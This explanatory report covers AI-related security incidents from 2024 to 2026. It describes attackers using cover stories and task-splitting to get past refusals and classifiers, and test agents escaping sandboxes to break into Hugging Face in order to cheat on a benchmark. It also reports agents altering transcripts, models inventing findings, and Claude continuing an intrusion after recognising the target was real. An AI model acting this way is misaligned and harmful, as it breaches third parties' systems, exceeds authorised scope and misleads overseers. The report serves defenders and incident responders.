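# Security incidents involving AI models from major developers, and the responses to them

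## What these incidents are and how a security response works

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of problems that require building a working attack on flawed software, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later.

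The case belongs to a wider group of security incidents involving models from the major AI developers. People have used commercial models to attack others since 2024, and in 2026 several developers found that models had entered outside companies' systems during testing. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, follows federal law in defining an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates laws or security policies. This definition does not require a human attacker or intent, although all of the guide's examples start from "an attacker".

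In most of these cases, the model ran as an agent, meaning that software called it in a loop and gave it tools so that it could take many actions on its own to complete a task. This software, which also sets the model's instructions and limits, is called a harness.

### Who wanted the attack

In misuse, a person directs a model to attack someone. According to Digitpatrox, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had built a framework that made its model Claude act as an intrusion agent, with people stepping in only at critical moments.

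A hijacked tool is a victim's own AI tool that an attacker turns against them. For example, a company's coding assistant could read a document containing instructions planted by an outsider, follow them, and hand over the company's passwords. The attacker would not need an AI model of their own.

In an unintended intrusion, a model enters an outside system while pursuing some other task, without anyone having requested or authorised the intrusion. OpenAI's models did this at Hugging Face. A partial precedent is the Morris worm, a self-spreading program of 1988 that also began as an experiment and got loose. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked how the two cases differ. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote the worm's methods of attack, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote the attack on Hugging Face.

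The kind of incident largely determines who can prevent the next one. A developer can counter misuse by blocking requests and closing accounts. The owner of a tool can guard against hijacking by limiting what the tool may read and act on. The developer or its testing partner runs the model during testing, so they are responsible for containing it to prevent unintended intrusions.

Some cases fall between these kinds. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company told Claude to break into a fictional firm and said that there was no internet access. The machine did have internet access, and the fictional firm's name matched a real company's domain. In four runs Claude attacked the real company. People had asked for an attack, but on a target they believed did not exist. It still counts as an unintended intrusion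 because nobody had authorised access to the real company's systems. Claude's part is harder to judge. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

### Why developers test models for hacking, and with safeguards off

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Developers run these tests before release to learn what a model could do if misused and how strong its safeguards need to be. Anthropic started in February 2025 by testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In each challenge, the player must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of secret data, called the flag, as proof. The format deliberately leaves the method to the player.

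Released models come with safeguards, mainly classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), system prompts (standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds), and automatic reviews of risky actions. Testers usually switch these off because a low score with the safeguards on could mean either that the model is weak or that the classifier blocked its answers, and the developer needs to know which. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says its reason for disabling the classifiers is to estimate the most that a model can do.

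The models in Anthropic's incidents ran with safeguards switched off, but Anthropic stresses that they still had their safety training and were not the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in tests. That training was the only thing in the models' own set-up that could hold them back. Both companies said afterwards that the safeguards on their released products would have blocked or flagged much of what happened, though this is their own assessment. Without those safeguards, containing the models depended on the isolation of the test environment.

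These tests also put unusual pressure on a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in probing their surroundings and getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand will probably appear.

### What a sandbox is supposed to guarantee

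A sandbox is a computing environment that its builders intend to keep separate from other systems and usually from the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the machine that the sandbox runs on. Network isolation controls what the model can reach from that machine. A sandbox can be strong in one kind of isolation and weak in another.

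Since its incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers to block internet access by default, allow connections only to the model, and check the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to watch each run live and end it if the model leaves its assigned scope.

Full isolation is inconvenient, though, because software work depends on downloads. Programmers install ready-made software components, called packages, from online libraries called package registries, such as PyPI for the programming language Python. OpenAI wanted its agents to install packages without touching the public internet, so it gave them access to an internal service that fetched and stored packages for them. That service could reach the internet, and the agents got out by exploiting a flaw in it. In Anthropic's three July cases, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so the models did not need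 to break out.

A system described as having "no internet access" can also still have some. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cites a finding from earlier in 2026 by the security firm Check Point. ChatGPT's code-running sandbox blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed another routine kind, which could carry data out and commands back in. OpenAI fixed the problem in February, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

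### The vocabulary of a break-in

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not permit, and an exploit is a working method of using that weakness. A zero-day is a vulnerability that somebody exploits before the software's maker knows about it. No fix exists yet, so defenders have to rely on other layers of protection. The flaw that let OpenAI's agents out was a zero-day.

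Many break-ins rely on a credential, which is a password, key or token that grants access to a system, rather than on a flaw in the software. The system treats whoever holds the credential as its rightful owner. People often leave credentials in public files by accident, and OpenAI's agents searched for these and used them.

An intruder usually starts with limited access, perhaps to a single program with few rights on one machine. It then tries to gain higher privileges, which means turning an ordinary account into one with administrator rights (on many systems the most powerful account is called "root"). Next, it uses what it found on one computer, often more credentials, to enter another, which is called lateral movement. How far it gets depends on how well the owner has separated systems from one another. The most important are the production systems, which serve real customers, rather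 than those developers use to try things out.

Package registries are also a route of attack. An attacker who gets a malicious package into a registry can run code on every machine that installs it, including machines the attacker does not know about.

### The stages of a response

In practice, the stages of incident response described below overlap, and their order can change. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues dropped the older NIST description of incident response as a cycle that a separate team could complete in a day or two, and they advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

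Detection comes first. Monitoring software records what happens on networks and machines, filters flag unusual events, and people decide whether those amount to an incident. Most unusual events are harmless, and the early signs of an incident are faint. By the time the signs are obvious, the damage may be much greater. Some warnings come from outside, and the NIST guide tells organisations to take them seriously. One of its examples is a call from a stranger who says that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs, and AI developers should now expect similar calls.

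Containment means keeping the incident from spreading. Responders disconnect machines, disable accounts and replace ("rotate") stolen credentials. They must choose whether to do this immediately, because an intruder who does not know that anyone is watching will reveal more. Nelson and colleagues accept that some organisations let an attacker continue under observation, but warn that the attacker may use the delay to gain more access or reach other systems. When agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations, the UK AI Security Institute had the incident contained within about an hour of its discovery.

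Attribution means establishing who was behind an intrusion. When AI is involved, investigators compare traces to identify both the model that acted and the person or organisation running it. OpenAI tied its models to the Hugging Face break-in partly because it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up.

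Responders must next formally notify customers, partners, regulators and sometimes the police, separately from any statement to the press. If the intruder used a zero-day, they must also tell the software's maker, preferably before the public finds out, so that it can prepare a fix. This is known as responsible disclosure. Responders may also share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as network addresses or file signatures, so that other organisations can check whether the same intruder reached them.

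Public disclosure tends to come while much is still unknown. OpenAI called its findings of July 21 preliminary and added to them twice in the next eight days. Early accounts also come from parties with something at stake. The SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's first statement with suspicion, arguing that a story about a model too capable to contain also serves as advertising. That advice was reasonable at the time, but Hugging Face's own reconstruction and an outside investigation have since confirmed the core of the story.

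In remediation, responders delete what the intruder left behind, close the way in, rebuild machines from clean copies and tighten controls to prevent a repeat. Nelson and colleagues say that responders may also need to replace hardware if the intruder is very skilled and their methods remain partly unknown.

A post-mortem is the published account of an incident's causes, course and remedies. Many companies write it in a "blameless" style, looking for faults in systems and procedures rather than in individuals. This encourages staff to be candid, but it can also leave readers unsure who made which decisions.

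### When the intruder is a model

A developer whose model breaks into a computer system may have a transcript of the break-in, which a human intruder would not provide. A transcript records one agent run, including the agent's actions, their results and often its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before and between actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 such transcripts at OpenAI and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

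The victim has far less information. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could list more than 17,000 recorded events and describe the intruder's route through its systems, but it did not know which model had broken in or why. Its later, fuller timeline, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The company could build this timeline because, while fighting off the intrusion, it had recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside machine that the agent was using as a base. Most victims will not recover such logs. The traces can also mislead. The training organisation SANS points out that this sort of intruder does not pause between phases or let up after failures, and that it leaves behind partly invented evidence, while most response plans assume the opposite.

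This gap in evidence can reverse the usual order of a response. Anthropic found its July cases by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, so it knew which model was responsible before any victim knew of a break-in. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had not searched, quite possibly nobody would have discovered the break-ins.

Transcripts also have limits. Those at OpenAI were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of them. The data was missing a small part of the activity, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Even a complete chain of thought may not settle what a model believed. At the end of August, Anthropic was still trying to establish to what extent its models had understood that they were on the real internet.

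Access to the records can also be limited. OpenAI decided which of its non-public information Wijk and colleagues could publish, though they report that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. When someone misuses a model, the developer has a transcript only if the attacker used the developer's own service. Hugging Face at first thought its intruder might be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. If it had been, only the attacker would have had the full record.

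## People using commercial models to attack, 2024 to November 2025

On February 14, 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with ties to governments. Microsoft calls them Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon (China), Crimson Sandstorm (Iran), Emerald Sleet (North Korea) and Forest Blizzard (Russian military intelligence). According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly used the company's models to look up public information, translate texts, look for coding errors and run basic coding tasks.

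Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail. Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communications and radar, possibly because of the war in Ukraine. Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up access or information. Crimson Sandstorm had a model write phishing emails, including one that claimed to be from an international development agency, and asked how to disable antivirus software. Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine, and the model declined its request for help with code that looked malicious.

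OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public non-AI tools already provided. Outside security experts had reached the same conclusion when they tested the model. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models it monitored, and no particularly novel technique. This judgement was reasonable for the chatbots of early 2024, which gave advice that a person then had to carry out, but it was out of date by the middle of 2025.

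The companies found these users through Microsoft, which tracked more than 300 hacking groups, watched the servers and accounts it had already tied to them, and told OpenAI what it saw. This search could miss a group that Microsoft did not know or one using new infrastructure.

### Data extortion with a coding agent

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that hackers using Claude were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations in March 2025. Later that year, they began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them.

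Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the first large case of this kind. A criminal the company labels GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data, then demanded money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal relied only on the threat of publication, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware normally does.

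Claude Code takes standing instructions from a file that the user can write. The criminal used this file to set out preferred methods and a cover story about testing network security under official support contracts. Claude Code still made many of the choices, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN access points, which staff use to reach their employer's network from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins it identified the most important servers, extracted credentials and advised on reaching further machines. When security software detected the criminal's tools, it rewrote them or disguised them as ordinary programs. It then extracted and organised the stolen data, which included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and defence documents under US export controls.

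Claude Code also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note. A note could cite the victim's finances, its number of employees and the regulations a leak would break. For some victims, Claude Code drew up "profit plans" that compared extortion with other ways of making money from the data, such as selling it or blackmailing individual donors. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000. Deadlines were 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic does not say how many victims paid.

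Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical indicators with partners. Its analysts seem to have found the criminal by searching for suspicious use, rather than through an automatic alarm. In describing a later case, Anthropic says that "ad hoc threat hunting" uncovered both that case and this one. If so, a fairly simple cover story was enough to get past the automatic safeguards while the criminal attacked one organisation after another.

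### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on November 13. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims.

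The operators built a software framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. It gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. In a shorter web version of the report, Anthropic says instead that the operators told Claude it was an employee of such a firm.

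Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

- **Choosing targets.** A person entered a target, and the framework set Claude to work on several targets in parallel.
- **Reconnaissance.** Claude mapped the targets' systems and looked for valuable ones, such as databases.
- **Finding and testing flaws.** Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and checked that they would work. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
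- **Moving through the network.** Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. People approved their use on particularly sensitive systems.
- **Taking data.** Claude searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. A person approved what to take away.
- **Documentation.** Claude recorded the stolen credentials, the data and the progress of the attack, so that another operator could continue.

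Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers also use. The framework connected Claude to them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to outside software.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

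The fullest account of how Anthropic caught the group came a month later, at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on December 17. Committee members had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on November 26, asking him to testify about the campaign (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the hearing. The transcript is *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

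Graham said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. One of its automated systems, which include classifiers and pattern-matching rules, raised an alert that led to a human investigation. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the group's accounts may have stayed active for days after the first alert. During that time it also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic also shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers, and improved its classifiers.

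Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the group had hidden its origin behind a private network, divided the work into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model. Magaziner thought that a request to find one's own weaknesses should be flagged immediately. Such a rule would also flag honest security testers, who make the same request.

### How much of the work Claude did

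Anthropic estimated in its full report that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, but in the web version it gave the same figure for the whole campaign. It based the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, and published no calculation.

The figure apparently leaves out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the entire system. Counting it would raise the human share, but the more often the group reused the framework, the smaller the increase would be.

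Anthropic gave times for two examples from the intrusions. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours stealing from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People accounted for at most about 14 percent of the total time in each, taking the longest human time and the shortest machine time. This fits the estimate, but time is a poor measure of importance. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's count, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign. Graham's preliminary comparison to a ten-person team under one human manager is probably a better description than a percentage.

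Anthropic also corrected the web version, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. On November 14, a day after publication, the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The error matters because Anthropic had argued in the full report that the request rate proved autonomous operation. Several requests per second is still too fast for someone typing, so software must have been sending them. But the operators' framework was also software, so the rate alone doesn't establish how much Claude decided for itself.

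### What account data can and cannot show

A provider can see what a user asks its model, what the model answers, and any files or tool results that pass through the model. It can also see which network addresses the account connects from and when the account is active. To work out who the user is, the provider compares this information with what other investigators know.

Developers can sometimes identify attackers by the addresses they use to open accounts. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts using addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts before the group had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the others. In other cases, developers can identify attackers by the content of their prompts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat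 Tracker* (2025), an Iranian group asked Google's model Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used the address and key to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

Evidence from outside the provider's service can confirm that a user did more than experiment. After a Russian-speaking developer had Claude write malware, samples appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service.

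For GTG-1002, Graham cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its location, and said the targets matched known Chinese interests. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, as well as evidence he could not disclose.

The working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share China's time zone and attackers can fake their schedule. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used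 catalogue of attackers and their methods, has the cautious label "likely China nexus". It closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds no independent confirmation.

Some politicians claimed more than the evidence supported. Magaziner described the campaign as the Chinese government's first AI-powered attack on US organisations. Anthropic had said the targets were in multiple countries, and Graham referred in his written testimony to "foreign governments and global companies".

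Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not know what the operators did with other models or by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) covers two operations, apparently from China, whose operators seem to have also used or tried to use another US developer's models. Neither developer alone could have seen the whole of such an operation. Because a model's record of a break-in can include invented credentials and successes, the provider needs the victim's confirmation or other evidence that the break-in happened.

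### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the GTG-1002 report had no indicators of compromise, described only familiar techniques that defenders could already detect, and gave them nothing to act on. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had agreements, but did not want to make them public.

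This deals with only part of the complaint. Partners could search their systems for the group, but organisations outside the arrangement could not, and independent researchers could not check Anthropic's account. There was little disagreement about the techniques, because Graham also told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new ones. Anthropic's claim was about the speed and scale at which a few people could use existing methods.

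Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had stepped in. Anthropic's examples and its count of decision points partly address these questions, but outsiders cannot verify the numbers without prompts, logs or a list of failures.

Others doubted the models could do what Anthropic described. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* cites Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe attackers could get more out of the models than anyone else could. Other sceptics accepted that AI speeds up tasks such as analysing logs, but had found that agents needed human input to complete multi-step tasks and automated attacks little better than decades-old tools.

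Klein conceded some of this, telling CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". But by the end of 2025 there was already little reason to doubt that agents in general could carry out intrusions. At the December hearing, the security investor Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an autonomous agent outperformed nine of ten participants in a test on a live network, and 82 percent of the flaws it reported were real. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July showed conclusively that agents can carry out long intrusions. Neither the study nor the break-in shows what Claude did for GTG-1002, and Anthropic's account is still the main evidence for that.

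Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt". Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since the report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence and Anthropic sells AI that can do this. The company said it published the report to help others strengthen their defences. It also disclosed that its safeguards had failed for up to two weeks and that its model had invented results, both of which reflect poorly on its product. The commercial interest is a good reason to want outside verification, but it does not show that the account is false.

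Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model rather than a private one, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. That is hard to reconcile with the effort that, according to Graham, the group put into hiding. The choice was also not unusual, since two Chinese groups had used OpenAI's models by early 2024 and others were using Gemini in 2025.

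### Google's findings from the same year

Google published a report on November 5, eight days before Anthropic's. State-linked groups from China, Iran and North Korea had used Gemini at every stage of their operations, from researching targets to stealing data. The kind of pretext that worked on Claude also worked on Gemini. When a China-linked group asked for help finding flaws in a system it had already broken into, Gemini refused, but it gave useful help after the group claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest. The Iranian group that exposed its control server had posed as a student working on a final project. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

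Google Threat Intelligence Group also described five malware families that make some use of AI:

| Malware | What the AI component does | Status in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRUITSHELL | Carries prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools | Used in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software misses it | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write malicious scripts while the ransomware runs | Experimental |
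| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect files and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's machine to search for more secrets | Used in operations |

Google presented this as a new phase in which attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity, but the individual cases are more modest. PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything, and its developer had disabled the self-update function in some samples. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. The Russian group APT28, which overlaps with Forest Blizzard from the 2024 disclosures, used it against Ukraine. The malware sent fixed requests to the model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's service and ran the commands it returned. The model made far fewer decisions than Claude did for GTG-1002.

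Google's evidence for PROMPTSTEAL is easier to check, however. Google published the prompts and named the model, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported the same malware as LAMEHUG. The malware used neither Gemini nor Claude, so Google and Anthropic would not have found it in their account records.

Anthropic suggested that its espionage case probably reflected how attackers were using all leading models. Google's report offers little support for this. It includes no campaign in which Gemini ran most of an intrusion, and it repeatedly says that Gemini made the groups more productive rather than giving them new capabilities. The findings may differ because the attackers in Anthropic's two big cases used a coding agent, while most of Google's examples involve people asking for advice or code. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)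 still described attackers' gains in reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware development in the last quarter of 2025 as productivity gains.

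## Attacks by people in 2026, and attacks that turn a victim's own AI tool against it

A state-backed group with its own attack framework ran GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of September 2025. In the next large case involving Claude, one person apparently acted alone.

### The theft of Mexican government data

On February 25, 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported that an unknown attacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. According to Claims Journal (2026), the attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find vulnerabilities in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft. The attacker started with the federal tax authority in December 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. Other targets included the electoral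 institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

Gambit first counted ten agencies and a financial institution as victims of a campaign that lasted about a month. In its fuller April report, it counted at least nine public bodies and said the campaign ran until mid-February, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Both times, it put the number of stolen records at about 195 million. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records cannot each represent a different living citizen.

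Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent. The attacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws, and kept pressing. Claude eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data.

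Gambit knew models were involved because it had logs of the attacker's conversations, according to VPN Central's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Generate Exploits and Steal Mexican Government Data*. Such logs are far better evidence than the speed or style of an attack, and outsiders rarely get them. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic seems to have learned of this attack from Gambit, whereas it had found GTG-1002 itself. Gambit held back its full report until April 10 to give the victims more time to respond.

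OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) mentions the authorities' denial but still classes the theft as real. The figures for what the attacker took come from Gambit alone.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, so it is hard to say what Claude gave them that they lacked. They mixed manual techniques with automation, so they probably had some skill already. Gambit's main finding about the models was that they greatly shortened the work. The models also let one person attack many agencies and then make sense of a very large amount of data, which would normally take a team.

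### An intrusion seen from the victim's side

On May 10, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion. It concluded from the attacker's commands that an AI agent had run the later stages. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) called it the first such intrusion that Sysdig's researchers had captured.

The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser. A fix was already available. The attacker collected cloud credentials from the machine, used them to obtain a key to another server, and copied an internal database from there. Sysdig had seen earlier attackers get in and use cloud credentials in a similar way, so the argument that an AI agent was involved depends mainly on the last stage.

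Clark tried to determine whether someone had written the commands in advance or a model was composing them during the attack. One batch of commands opened with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Such a note would serve no purpose in a finished script. A person might type one, but the attacker worked through eight short sessions, some of them overlapping, from six network addresses, at a pace Clark considers too fast for a human. The commands also separated and shortened their output in ways that would help a model read it, and the attacker repeatedly took a password or a name from one result and used it in the next step.

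Clark also argues that the attacker guessed what the database contained, because it requested a table called "credential" that does not exist in the software the other table names resembled. This argument is weaker than the others because the attacker had listed the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. The other signs still make an agent the most likely explanation, but they do not show which model it used. Sysdig did not name the model or the victim, and a note in Chinese is weak evidence of who was running the agent.

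Sysdig put the whole intrusion at under an hour, but its own timeline runs to about 69 minutes. Forty-eight of those minutes passed between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen cloud credentials. The attacker then needed just under six minutes to finish, and the last stage, which included copying the database, took 113 seconds. A defender had most of an hour to replace the credentials after noticing the first break-in, but almost no time if they noticed only the last stage.

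Clark says agents reduce the effort an attack takes rather than add new capabilities. A skilled attacker could already have written a script for this victim, but that would have taken time, and the attacker might have had to start again for the next victim. An agent can examine an unfamiliar system and adapt to it. Clark therefore advises defenders to watch for what an intruder is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database, because the exact commands will differ each time. On May 29 Sysdig saw a second intrusion through the same flaw, and this time it attributed every stage to an agent.

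### What the developers reported

The best available numbers on how common this kind of attack is come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement.

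The authors also gave each user a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The authors acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They left out banned accounts for which they had too little detail, so the percentages do not describe all misuse of Claude. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques as GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100. Unlike them, GTG-1002 had software that let Claude carry out one stage after another.

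Anthropic published its latest misuse report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on September 10. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the Mexican case is not among its cyber case studies. The main ones are:

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Scale | What the AI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-20006 | Russian spies, consistent with the group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
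| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data of about 200 organisations taken through one software provider | Did nearly all the work in that operation |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched security products for unknown flaws |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days | Ran reconnaissance and attacks in parallel |
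| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Helped write a new exploit and a search engine for stolen personal data |

In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, which is very different from the 54 accounts out of 832. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were the most notable and novel it had seen, so they show the most capable misuse rather than typical misuse. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks.

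Anthropic says that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. Some of the attackers found new flaws, but they otherwise relied on familiar methods such as stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched machines. The company argues that AI has reduced the work involved, so that a lone activist can now run a campaign that used to take a team. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

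Stolen accounts make these attackers harder to trace. For a month, the activist used only other Anthropic customers' API keys, the credentials that let software call a model. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. The victim paid for the model use, and Anthropic's records showed it under the victim's name. A provider that relies on account details could easily suspect the wrong party.

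The September report includes indicators of compromise, which the GTG-1002 report lacked, and so addresses part of Kevin Beaumont's complaint about the earlier report. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, says its case studies are more detailed than those in OpenAI's reports, but notes that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the apparent growth comes from more attacks and how much from better detection.

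OpenAI's 2026 reports have dealt more with deception than with break-ins. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes the February report, which includes cases of a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia and people posing as law firms to defraud earlier scam victims. On October 8, OpenAI reported a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles with real news outlets under false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned in the two operations.

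### Tools turned against their owners

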